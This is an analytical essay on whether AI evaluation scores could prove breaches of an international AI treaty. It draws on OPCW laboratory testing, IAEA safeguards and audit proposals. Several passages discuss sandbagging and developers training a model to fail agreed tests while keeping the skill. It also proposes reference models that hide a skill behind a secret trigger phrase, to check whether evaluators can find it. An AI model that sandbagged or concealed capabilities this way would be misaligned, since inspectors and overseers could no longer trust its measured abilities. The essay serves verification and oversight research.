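# AI Evaluations as Evidence of Treaty Violations: Standards of Proof, Error Rates and Disputes

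## What an accusation needs and what an AI evaluation delivers

An AI evaluation is a structured test that produces a score or finding about what an AI model can do or tends to do. Companies run evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release, and government institutes run them to learn what new models make possible. The same tests could also serve as evidence under an international agreement on AI, which would be a more demanding use. If states agreed to forbid models above some level of capability, a state that suspected a breach would have to show that a particular model exceeded that level. A test result would be the most direct evidence it could offer, but the accused state would have strong reason to dispute how the testers obtained it.

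No agreement that limits AI capabilities appears to be in force as of late November 2026, so nobody has yet had to make or answer an accusation of violating one. AI evaluation is a young practice developed for other purposes, but states have a long record of accusing one another over nuclear material, chemical weapons and missile ranges.

### How a test becomes a score

A tester who wants to know how well a model can break into computer networks cannot try every network, so she picks or writes a sample of tasks to represent the whole ability. She has to judge which tasks belong, how hard they should be and how closely they resemble real work. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) relays advice from Ofir Press, the creator of a coding test called SWE-bench, that the best models should initially score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test, so that scores have room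 to rise as models improve. An inspectorate (the body that an agreement authorises to test, inspect and report) would instead need a test that separates models most sharply around the forbidden level.

A model's score also depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing effort that the tester uses to bring out its best performance. A model that gets one attempt at a bare question will usually do worse than the same model with worked examples, a code interpreter and a day of computing time. There is no natural stopping point, so somebody has to decide when to stop trying. Among researchers, this dependence on effort is harmless as long as the reader knows how much effort went in, but a treaty limit that names a percentage without a level of effort is incomplete.

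The model works inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and records what it does. Small choices in setting up the harness can change scores a lot. El Filali and Bedar report that a model trained on one chat format may fail badly when given raw text, and that with Google's Gemma models even the spacing of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads, can shift results. For agents, which take many steps on their own with tools, results also depend on which files exist at the start and which outside services the harness imitates. One fault El Filali and Bedar describe is a task that never mentions a file path that the grading program expects, so the model can pass only by guessing the path.

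The tester then has to grade the model's answers. On multiple-choice questions, a program can compare the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers. This is cheap and easy to reproduce, but it can overstate the ability of a model that happens to suit the format. Free-form work is harder to grade because two correct answers may look nothing alike. Human experts grade it best, but they are slow and expensive. A tester can use another AI model instead, but that model's biases then affect the scores.

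Finally, the tester has to turn many passes and failures into one number, and an agent that succeeds at a task once may fail it the next time. The tester must decide whether one success in five attempts counts, for example. El Filali and Bedar hold that an agent that works only intermittently may be unacceptable even if its average looks strong. That is right for a buyer who wants a dependable tool, but under a treaty on dangerous abilities the same record is a reason to count the ability as present, since an attacker may need to succeed only once.

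These choices matter less for some purposes than for others. A developer checking that a change has not broken a model only needs to see whether the score drops. A customer choosing between models only needs a stable ranking. A researcher measuring how capable a model is in absolute terms has the hardest task, and a treaty limit of 50% would also need an absolute score. El Filali and Bedar call measuring absolute capability the most methodologically fragile kind of evaluation, because there is no widely accepted way to define such abilities even in people.

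Evaluations can also trigger too early to support an accusation. El Filali and Bedar adopt a definition that treats them as early warnings, "intended to trigger before a model actually reaches a dangerous capability". An evaluation can therefore work as intended when it flags a model that is still below the threshold, but a charge that the same model breaches the treaty would be false.

Legislators have so far left the method open. Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". El Filali and Bedar point out that the Act offers little guidance beyond this, so the makers define the test. A domestic regulator can perhaps accept this, because it can follow up with questions and orders. A treaty that did the same would let each party define its own test.

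### What the accuser has to show

A noncompliance charge is a formal claim, by a state or an international body, that a party has broken an agreement. Who may bring one depends on the agreement. The United States charged Russia directly in 2014 with breaching the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned a class of ground-launched missiles. Nuclear safeguards cases go through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under Article XII of its Statute, inspectors report to the agency's director general, who passes the report to a board of member states. If the board finds noncompliance, it reports this to the UN Security Council.

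That sequence separates three acts that are easy to confuse when the evidence is a test score. The first is measurement, which yields a statement such as "this model completed 56% of these tasks under these conditions". The second is concluding that a party crossed a limit, which also requires an interpretation of what the agreement forbids, some allowance for error, and confidence that the tested model is the one the party holds. The third is deciding how to respond, since states may agree that a breach happened and still prefer a quiet warning to sanctions.

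Inside an AI company, one organisation can do all three. El Filali and Bedar describe evaluation as a decision tool whose results directly affect whether a company releases a model, widens its use or rolls it back. A company that misreads a score and holds a model back may lose some weeks, but an inspectorate that acted on the same mistake would wrongly accuse a government of violating a treaty.

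Measurements can be wrong in two ways. A false positive, or false alarm, is a finding of breach against a party that complied, as when a speed camera records a car at 53 in a 50 zone when it was doing 49. A false negative, or missed breach, is a failure to detect a real breach, as when the camera records 49 but the car was doing 53.

The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be before a body may find a breach. An English criminal court must be sure that a man committed an assault before it convicts him, but a civil court can order him to pay the victim damages if he more likely than not did it, so the same evidence can be enough for damages but not for a conviction. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence leaves the question open. A taxpayer who claims a business expense without evidence will usually lose the deduction, because she must show that she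 spent the money. Researchers who publish a benchmark score need neither concept, because they can report the number with its uncertainty and leave the question open without either side losing.

### A model at 56%

In a hypothetical case, an agreement forbids any model that completes more than 50% of a defined class of tasks. The inspectorate runs a party's model on 200 tasks from that class, and it completes 56% of them. The party denies any breach.

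The party's lawyers can challenge the score on several grounds. The 200 tasks are a sample, and another 200 might have given a different score. A second laboratory, with its own harness, might not get 56% on the same tasks. The party may also object that the inspectorate put more effort into elicitation than any real user would, or that the graders passed half-finished work. The accusing states may argue that the party was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in the test) and that the true figure is higher than 56%.

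Other questions concern the agreement more than the test. Did the parties add a guard band, a margin on top of the limit so that measurement error alone seldom produces a finding of breach? How sure must the inspectorate be, and may it declare a breach or only report the score? If doubt remains, is the party cleared, or must it prove that its model is under the limit? Better testing would shrink some of these disputes, but not those about what the parties agreed or left unsettled.

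### Where things stand in late November 2026

The United States and China have started talking about AI risks, and testing is on the agenda. At a summit in Washington in September, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the dialogue, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The two sides held a first session and planned another before the end of November, according to the same statement.

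On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides in the talks to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). This falls well short of common tests, let alone common limits, but it could give each government some idea of how the other arrives at its scores.

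The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, with few results. Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports no details of what these would be, when negotiators would draft them or how they would apply. Asked what minimal safeguards would mean, Trump said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to a Czech news report, iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. No exchange of testing practices appears to have followed so far.

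The most specific outcome concerned weapons. Bessent said that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, but VOA found no written statement of this from the talks. TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The governments also have not settled which operations count as major. A promise in that form gives an accuser no standard for judging whether a party has broken it.

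A binding limit on AI capabilities looks remote. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. According to VOA, Trump has also declared that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI.

The closest thing to a shared international testing body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so the Network does not give the United States and China a common laboratory. The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network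 of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, as DSIT, the British technology ministry, announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The Network's members compare methods, hold workshops and run joint tests, which help show whether different laboratories can reproduce one another's scores. One of these exercises covered AI agents and problems such as fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. It focused mainly on improving the tests, "not ranking models", according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). After the Network met in San Diego in December 2025, NIST (2026), the US standards agency, described the consensus on automated evaluations as preliminary. It added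 that the American member would continue to advocate for both US interests and good measurement science in the Network's discussions.

At its launch, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety. That mandate does not imply a power to find a state in breach, and there is no known capability limit for the Network to apply. The Network also takes care not to rank companies' models, so it is some way from being a body that would accuse a government.

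### Four views of what the score is worth

If an inspectorate one day reported a score of 56% against a limit of 50%, the finding could be interpreted in four ways. The most confident view is that evaluations can prove a breach, provided that the parties fix the tasks, the procedure and the tolerable error in advance. A more cautious view is that the score is a reason to open an inquiry, whose outcome would have to rest on other kinds of evidence. Those who worry most about hidden capabilities would require the accused party to show that it complies, since a low score may mean only that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do. The most sceptical view is that a finding of breach is a political judgment, which states will reach according to their interests and their trust in one another, whatever the score.

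## The view that evaluations can be made strong enough to prove a breach

People who think evaluations can prove a breach can accept that scores depend on the harness, the number of attempts and the grader. They can reply that these are ordinary faults in a young kind of measurement, each with a known remedy. Testers who use too few tasks can use more. If a limit doesn't specify elicitation, negotiators can add how many attempts, which tools and how much computing time are allowed. Laboratories with different harnesses can agree on one, and an inspectorate that doubts a grader can have a second grader mark the same work blind.

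Sampling error is the clearest example of a fault that can be fixed. Suppose the 200 tasks given to the model that scored 56% are a random draw from a large class. The standard error of the score is then √(0.56 × 0.44 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 63%. The party could therefore fairly say that its model may be under the 50% limit. Reducing this error takes money and more tasks, but no new discovery about AI. With 2,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 1.1 points and the interval narrows to between 54% and 58%.

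Other errors don't shrink as tasks are added. If a grading program wrongly accepts half-finished work, a test with 2,000 tasks will give a precise but wrong result. More tasks also won't help if the party hands over a weaker model than the one it uses. To catch these errors, someone has to check the testers' methods and the party's records.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to rate how much confidence an outside audit of an AI company deserves. Auditors would use non-public information to check the company's claims about safety and security. The table summarises the levels, with cost estimates that Brundage and colleagues call very uncertain.

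| Level | Duration | What auditors can detect | What they cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that appear under standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least | Negligence; selective use of favourable test results | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
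| AAL-3 (high) | Several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Compromised monitoring systems or hardware supply chains; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

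At AAL-1, auditors query the model through an interface much as a customer would, but they also get several versions of it and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. They run their own private tests and take most of what the company tells them on trust. AAL-2 adds samples of training logs, records of how the company used its computers, and interviews with staff in several departments. The auditors rerun some of the company's evaluations and look inside the model for signs of sandbagging. They also compare statistical signatures to check that the model they tested is the one the company has deployed.

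AAL-3 auditors can examine the internals and training data of every model and look into any decision they choose. They also keep accounts of the company's computing power, so a large secret training run would show up as a gap in those accounts. But Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

AAL-4, which Brundage and colleagues call "treaty-grade", is their answer to that sceptic. They suggest the United States and China may eventually need it to verify cooperation on basic safety standards. Auditors at this level assume that the company has ample resources and will cheat whenever it can. They rely on logs that reveal tampering and on hardware attestation, in which chips produce evidence of what they ran that is hard for their owner to forge. Inspectors arrive unannounced, technicians destroy sample chips to look for hidden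 changes, and employees can earn a bounty for reporting undeclared computing power. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-4 infeasible at the time but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if large investments began soon.

AAL-4 gets its strength mainly from hardware, records and inspections, and adds very little evaluation. Brundage and colleagues give an example in which AAL-4 auditors cite no test score and conclude from hardware attestation and logs that a developer complied with limits on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a purpose. Logs show that a training run took place and how large it was, but not how well the resulting model breaks into networks. If an agreement limits that capability, checking compliance still requires a test, and AAL-4 does little to make the test more accurate.

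An accuser may not need AAL-4, though. Most of what the two upper levels add is meant to rule out hidden models, which a party must do to show that it complies. An accuser needs only one model above the limit. The inspectorate doesn't have to account for the country's other data centres if it has that model and can show whose it is. Proof of a breach could therefore become possible well before treaty-grade proof of compliance.

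An accused government would probably cooperate less than the companies that Brundage and colleagues have in mind. The audits they propose are collaborations in which a company may fix problems before the auditors publish, although auditors could draw adverse inferences if a company refused access without justification.

### How the OPCW examines its laboratories

The best precedent for this view comes from chemistry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans the production and use of chemical weapons. When it needs a sample analysed outside its own laboratory, it uses laboratories it has designated. OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 of them in 24 countries as of March, four of them temporarily suspended. The list includes laboratories in the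 United States, Russia, China, Iran, India and Pakistan, so governments that distrust one another have submitted to the same examination.

To be designated by the OPCW, a laboratory needs accreditation under an international quality standard and at least two As and a B in its three latest OPCW proficiency tests. A designated laboratory must normally take a test every year. If it does badly, the OPCW can suspend it or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples. The laboratory of Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, for example, fell below the required standard when it scored C, C and B in its last three tests.

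For each test, an assisting laboratory prepares samples spiked with chemicals that the organisers know but the participants don't. The rules for reporting and scoring go back to OPCW's *Criteria for Acceptable Performance of Laboratories in Proficiency Testing* (1997), which gave participants 15 days to report their findings. A participant should identify each chemical by at least two different techniques with consistent results, and must attach all the supporting data. It earns a point for each correct identification and loses one for each chemical it misses.

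A false positive is penalized far more heavily than a missed chemical. A laboratory that reports a chemical that was not in the sample, and could not have formed there, fails the whole test and receives an F (OPCW, 2025). In the 50th test, a Brazilian navy laboratory got credit for four chemicals but received an F because it also reported one that was not there (OPCW, 2022). An Algerian police laboratory that got credit for only two chemicals received a D. Either kind of laboratory must explain in writing what went wrong and what it has done about it before it may try again.

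This severity fits the purpose of the work. An OPCW poster from about 2014 on sampling and analysis calls impurities and false positives the biggest challenge, because a false positive has "far-reaching implications in terms of politics and international relations".

The tests are hard even for experienced chemists. In the 58th test, which ended in March 2026, 12 of the 25 regular participants identified all seven chemicals with enough evidence (OPCW, 2026). A Hungarian army laboratory named all seven correctly but got credit for none, because its data did not support the identifications. Nobody received an F in that test, but three of the 22 participants in the 26th test failed for reporting false positives (OPCW, 2010), and OPCW (2022) counted seven false positive chemicals in the 51st. These errors show why the OPCW keeps testing laboratories that have already qualified. The figures don't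 measure whether laboratories have improved, because the participants and the chemicals change between tests.

### What happens to a real sample

Inspectors divide a sample into eight portions, according to the OPCW poster. They give one to the inspected state as a reference, use two for analysis on site and keep five in case they need outside laboratories. If they do, at least two laboratories receive portions.

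The OPCW's own laboratory adds two more vials to each package: a blank, which contains similar material without any banned chemical, and a control sample, to which it has added a known chemical. If a testing laboratory finds a banned chemical in the blank, its equipment may be contaminated or its methods faulty. If it misses the chemical in the control sample, its failure to find anything in the real sample is weak evidence that the sample is clean.

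OPCW's *Off-Site Sample-Handling Exercise* (2003) describes a rehearsal of the whole procedure. A laboratory in Singapore prepared the sample that stood in for real evidence. The OPCW packed portions of it with identical-looking blanks and control samples, and sent one set to each of three laboratories, in Britain, South Africa and the United States. All three found the chemical in the control sample and reported nothing in the blank. They also found the same banned or restricted chemical in the main sample. One laboratory found a second such chemical, but only after concentrating the sample significantly.

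The system has since handled real accusations. After the attack on Ghouta in Syria in August 2013, the OPCW split the samples and sent them to two designated laboratories. Both found sarin, a nerve agent, as the OPCW's former director-general Uzumcu (2024) recalled in a speech.

In 2018 four laboratories analysed samples from Salisbury, the English city where a nerve agent had poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter. CTV News' *OPCW chief rejects Russia claim of 2nd Salisbury nerve agent* reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then said a Swiss laboratory had found BZ, a different chemical agent, and its precursor in the samples. The OPCW's director-general replied, in *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018), that the OPCW itself had put the precursor in the control sample, so the laboratories were supposed to find it. The control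 worked as a check on the laboratories, but it also gave the accused government something to dispute. Other governments could not check the director-general's explanation against the laboratories' full reports, because the OPCW withholds those from states to protect the laboratories' identities.

### The same checks for AI evaluators

An AI inspectorate could copy much of this procedure. Instead of spiked samples, it would keep a library of reference models whose capabilities it already knew. It could train one model on a narrow skill, such as exploiting a certain kind of software flaw, until the model performed reliably, and keep a harmless twin without that training. Evaluators would receive both under code names and report which had the skill. Anyone who reported it in the harmless twin would fail, and could not work on real cases until they had found the cause of the error.

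Developers could train some reference models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a secret phrase. If an evaluator missed the skill, its clean results would deserve little trust. This test would matter most to an inspectorate that suspected sandbagging.

The requirement for two techniques and full data also carries over to AI evaluations. An evaluator might have to show a model's hacking skill both on automated exercises and on a realistic network with human graders, then submit the complete record of each attempt. An evaluator that got the right answer but lacked an adequate record would get no credit, like the Hungarian laboratory.

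Splitting the sample would be easier than in chemistry, because copies of a model are identical and don't decay. Each laboratory could have one, and the accused state could keep another under seal. But a copy of a leading AI model, unlike a portion of contaminated soil, is worth a great deal to a competitor, so the parties would have to agree on who may hold the copies and where.

Blanks may be the most useful practice to borrow from chemical analysis. Suppose the suspect model breaks into a simulated network. The inspectorate then runs a blank, the harmless twin of a reference model, through the same harness, and that model also breaks in. Either someone left the password in a file or the grading program accepts too much, and in both cases the first result proves nothing about the suspect model. Similarly, OPCW (1998) told laboratories that a chemical found at corresponding levels in a sample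 and its blank should not, in principle, count as one of the added chemicals.

The inspectorate would send each package to at least two laboratories, though it would have to measure whether AI laboratories agree as the chemists did. To avoid a repeat of the Salisbury dispute, the inspectorate could give the accused state an encrypted list of the code names before testing and the decryption key afterwards. The state could then confirm for itself which results came from its own model and which from the controls.

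It is harder to be sure what a reference model can do than what a spiked sample contains. A chemist knows that a water sample contains thiodiglycol because she added it. The maker of a reference model can know that it has a skill after watching it succeed many times, but she cannot be as sure that its harmless twin lacks the skill, because testers may not have found the right prompt. A tiny model that can barely write a sentence would be safely harmless, but it would be a poor blank because it is so unlike the suspect model. The most valuable controls would have true rates close to the limit, such as 48% or 52%, but testers could establish those rates only with the kind of evaluation that the controls are meant to check.

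### Where a capability differs from a chemical

What an AI model can do depends partly on what the tester gives it, whereas sarin has the same molecular structure in a British laboratory as in a Chinese one. A better instrument may detect a smaller amount of sarin in soil, but it doesn't affect whether the sarin was there.

Chemists face a mild version of this problem. In the 2003 exercise, the laboratory that concentrated its sample found something the others did not report. Concentrating a sample resembles elicitation, and the organisers had already dealt with it by setting a reporting threshold of 1 to 10 parts per million. Defenders of AI evaluation can point out that a treaty could likewise specify how much elicitation effort counts.

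But elicitation, unlike concentrating a sample, can add something that was not already there. If a tester shows a model ten worked examples of an attack and the model carries out an eleventh, it is fair to say that the examples brought out an existing ability. If the tester trains the model for a month on stolen hacking tools, the accused state could reasonably reply that the inspectorate built the capability itself. There is no clear boundary between these cases, so the parties would have to agree on one.

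The chemical precedent is also narrower than it looks, because OPCW's 1997 criteria describe the analysis of samples in designated laboratories as "primarily qualitative". Laboratories must identify the chemicals present, while measurements of quantity are welcome but not required. The OPCW's record therefore gives more support to a finding that a model can do a specific thing than to a finding that it scores 56% against a limit of 50%.

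Negotiators could therefore forbid specific feats. An agreement might ban any model that can, without human help, take control of a defined replica of a power company's network. One well-documented success would then provide most of the proof of a breach, provided that the harmless control had failed in the same setting. The drawback is that a model might be dangerous in many ways that no one had thought to list.

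### Banning a score under a fixed protocol

A stronger reply to the problem of elicitation is that the parties could ban a score under a fixed protocol instead of banning the capability itself. The agreement would specify how the inspectorate draws the tasks, which harness it uses, how many attempts the model gets, how much computing time it may use and how graders score the results. A model that scores above 50% under those conditions would then be in breach by definition.

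Drink-driving law works this way in many countries. It forbids driving above a set blood alcohol concentration, so the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the driver was impaired. A driver can still argue that the machine was faulty or that the police mixed up the samples, but his tolerance for alcohol is no defence. Under a fixed protocol, a state likewise could not object that the inspectorate had tried harder than any real user would, because it would have accepted that level of effort when it signed the treaty, before anyone knew whose model would exceed the limit.

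This reply makes the view much easier to defend, but it gives up the claim that the finding measures danger. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses construct validity, or whether a measurement supports the meaning people attach to it. The paper is about AI systems that judge people, such as hiring tools, and one remedy it proposes is that an institution whose evidence falls short should narrow its claim. A fixed protocol narrows the claim from "this model is too dangerous" to "this model scored above 50% on the agreed test". The second claim is far easier to prove, but a party could lawfully keep a model that scores 48% under the protocol and 80% with better tools.

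A developer who knows the protocol can also train a model to fail the agreed tasks while keeping the underlying skill. Drawing secret tasks from an agreed class makes this harder, although the developer can still train the model to fail the whole class. A high score remains good evidence of the skill once controls have ruled out leaked answers and lax grading, because a model seldom completes difficult tasks by luck. But a low score could come from a weak model or from a strong one trained to fail, and evaluators can't tell which from the protocol alone.

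The protocol would also become outdated. A model that scored 40% when the parties signed could be much more capable two years later because of better tools and prompting methods, even if nobody retrained it. A fixed protocol would not measure those gains, so the limit would become looser in practice. If a technical committee updates the protocol, the update could put a compliant model in breach without any change to the model, so its owner would want a say in the update and time to adjust.

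## The view that an evaluation should open an inquiry, not decide it

A fixed protocol makes a score easier to prove, but it doesn't establish whether the model is dangerous or how the party came to have it. On a more cautious view, the inspectorate should investigate both questions before it accuses anyone. A score of 56% against a limit of 50% would entitle it to read the training records, visit the data centre and ask how the party made the model. Any later charge would rest on something the party did, such as training a model in secret, filing a false declaration or keeping inspectors out.

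One argument for this view is that a mistaken inquiry does less harm than a mistaken accusation. If a lax grading program inflated the score, an inspectorate that only asked questions has taken up some of the party's time, and the training records may well show that the party complied. Had the inspectorate accused the party, it would have wronged a government and given every later suspect a reason to doubt its work. The inspectorate can therefore ask questions on weaker evidence than an accusation would require, so it should miss fewer breaches.

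Conduct is also easier to prove than capability, because evidence that a party ran a large training job without declaring it doesn't depend on how many attempts a tester allowed or how a grader marked half-finished work. Investigators can look for the job in chip inventories, electricity use, computer logs and employees' testimony, and an innocent error in one of these will seldom appear in the others. Blame is clearer too, because a model's abilities can surprise an honest developer, but a government that runs an undeclared data centre will struggle to claim it didn't know.

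### Two proposals built on conduct

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a complete agreement that divides the work in roughly this way. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt development before anyone builds AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Under Article XIII of their draft, a technical body may test models that parties have trained openly and within the limits, to help decide whether the limits need revising. The article doesn't make a high score a violation, but the body can propose a lower limit for everyone if models trained with a permitted amount of computing turn out to be more capable than expected.

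Other articles define the violations. Article IV bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of a computation). A party must report any run above 10²² FLOP in advance and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Article V requires parties to keep every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so the chips that a party may lawfully leave undeclared are of little use for a banned run. Further articles forbid certain research, unauthorised chip sales and retaliation against whistleblowers.

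Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by what the resulting model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training, so they used computing as a proxy. Their draft does ban one capability. Article I forbids superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspectorate could safely test whether a model can do that. Under the draft, therefore, if a party exceeds the Article IV limits without authorisation, the others may presume that it was trying to build superintelligence, whatever its model can actually do.

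The draft gives tests a more direct effect in one case, by letting the technical body order a pause if monitoring reveals worrying abilities during a model's training. A party that kept training would then presumably be in breach for defying the order, and could not easily defend itself by criticising the test.

When one party suspects another, the suspected party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to clarify. The accuser can then request a challenge inspection, which requires "credible information" about dangerous activity and gives inspectors access within 24 hours. The Executive Council would decide whether a violation took place only after that. But the Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and approves inspections by consensus, so each could veto an inspection of its own sites. An earlier online version, Article X of *If Anyone Builds It,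 Everyone Dies*, required only a majority.

Daley's proposal, published in War on the Rocks in August 2026, has a more modest aim. The United States and China would warn each other of large training runs but could keep building stronger models. Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would compare selected records with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggested noncompliance, the secretariat would request managed access, a visit on terms that let the host shield unrelated secrets. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what its consequences would be.

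A joint secretariat would be unusual between two states. AMC Insights (2026), which compared inspection arrangements across treaties, found that bilateral treaties rely on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time, while multilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors 47.4% of the time. AMC Insights argues that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. That would matter if the secretariat had to decide when a test result justified a visit.

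Daley's secretariat works from records of chip use, and Article XIII is about revising limits, so neither proposal uses a test score to trigger an inspection. Together, though, they suggest how a score could do so. A technical body that tests every declared model will learn how much capability a given amount of training usually produces. Suppose that models trained with 10²³ FLOP typically complete about 20% of the tasks in some class, and one party's model, declared at that size, completes 56%. The party may have found better training data, or the answers may have leaked. It may also have trained the model for longer than it declared, or on the output of a larger, secret model. Inspectors can't tell from the score which explanation is right, but they might be able to from logs and interviews.

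An evaluation used to open an inquiry can also be less accurate, because the inspectorate only has to compare models with one another. If a harness understated every model's score by ten points, the inspectorate couldn't rely on it to determine whether a model had exceeded a 50% limit, but could still use it to identify a model that scored far higher than its declared training could explain.

But inspections also carry risks. Daley points out in War on the Rocks that the same computing cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. An inspector who checks the size of one training run could also learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and where its bottlenecks are. If little evidence is needed to trigger an inspection, a rival could use inspections to look for secrets. Scher and colleagues cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in each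 party's territory, so frequent false alarms from a test could use up the quota on innocent sites.

### How far a score measures danger

A score may also be a poor guide to the danger that the parties fear. A government worried that AI will help amateurs make a virus can't test this by having amateurs try to make a dangerous one. It can instead test the model on virology questions and assume, perhaps wrongly, that a high score means the model would substantially help an amateur in the laboratory.

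In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have access to the internet alone. For eight weeks the participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each participant was in.

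Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The researchers had chosen models that did well on written biology tests, and leading models had outperformed experts on some of those tests. The chosen models ran without the filters that block dangerous requests. During the study, however, they often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and recommended wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

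The trial doesn't rule out that the models helped. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues put its chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success at about 36%. Participants with AI did better on four of the five tasks and had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also tested mid-2025 models, so it is weak evidence about the stronger models released since.

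Even so, the result would help an accused state. If its model scored above a limit on virology questions, the state could point out that novices with high-scoring models finished the work no more often than novices without them. The accuser would have no accepted way to estimate real help from a test score. It could reasonably use the score to ask who has access to the model and what they do with it. But the accuser would need evidence from people who had tried to use the model before claiming that it gives amateurs a dangerous ability.

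Rules about conduct can also be a poor guide to danger. The draft agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is slightly below the computing that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used to train its V3 model, and a training run above the limit might produce a harmless model. The better defence of such rules is that they give fair warning, because a party can estimate how much computing a run will use and cancel it before it exceeds the limit. Under a limit on test scores, a party may learn that it has exceeded the limit only after it has built the model.

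### From a sample to a board vote

Nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades. States that have renounced nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and inspectors measure it and watch the sites, with statistical goals for how often they should detect a loss. They also receive tips from national intelligence agencies and follow up on suspicious sites, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Baker found no known major failure of the strongest version of this system. An earlier version concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, and Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. An inquiry is therefore of limited use if inspectors can examine only what the state has declared.

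In a typical case, an inspector wipes a cloth over surfaces at a site, and a laboratory searches the cloth for specks of uranium. Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and enrichment raises that share. If a speck's enrichment level matches nothing the state has declared, the agency asks for an explanation. It may then seek documents, interviews, more samples or access to another site. After the director general reports the results, the 35 states on the agency's board vote on whether the results amount to noncompliance.

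In 2003 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found particles of highly enriched uranium at Natanz, where Iran was building an enrichment plant, and later at a workshop in Tehran. Iran had told the agency that it had not enriched any uranium. It now said that the particles came from imported parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and that the parts were already contaminated when they arrived. This was plausible, but it contradicted Iran's earlier claim that it had developed its centrifuges without foreign help.

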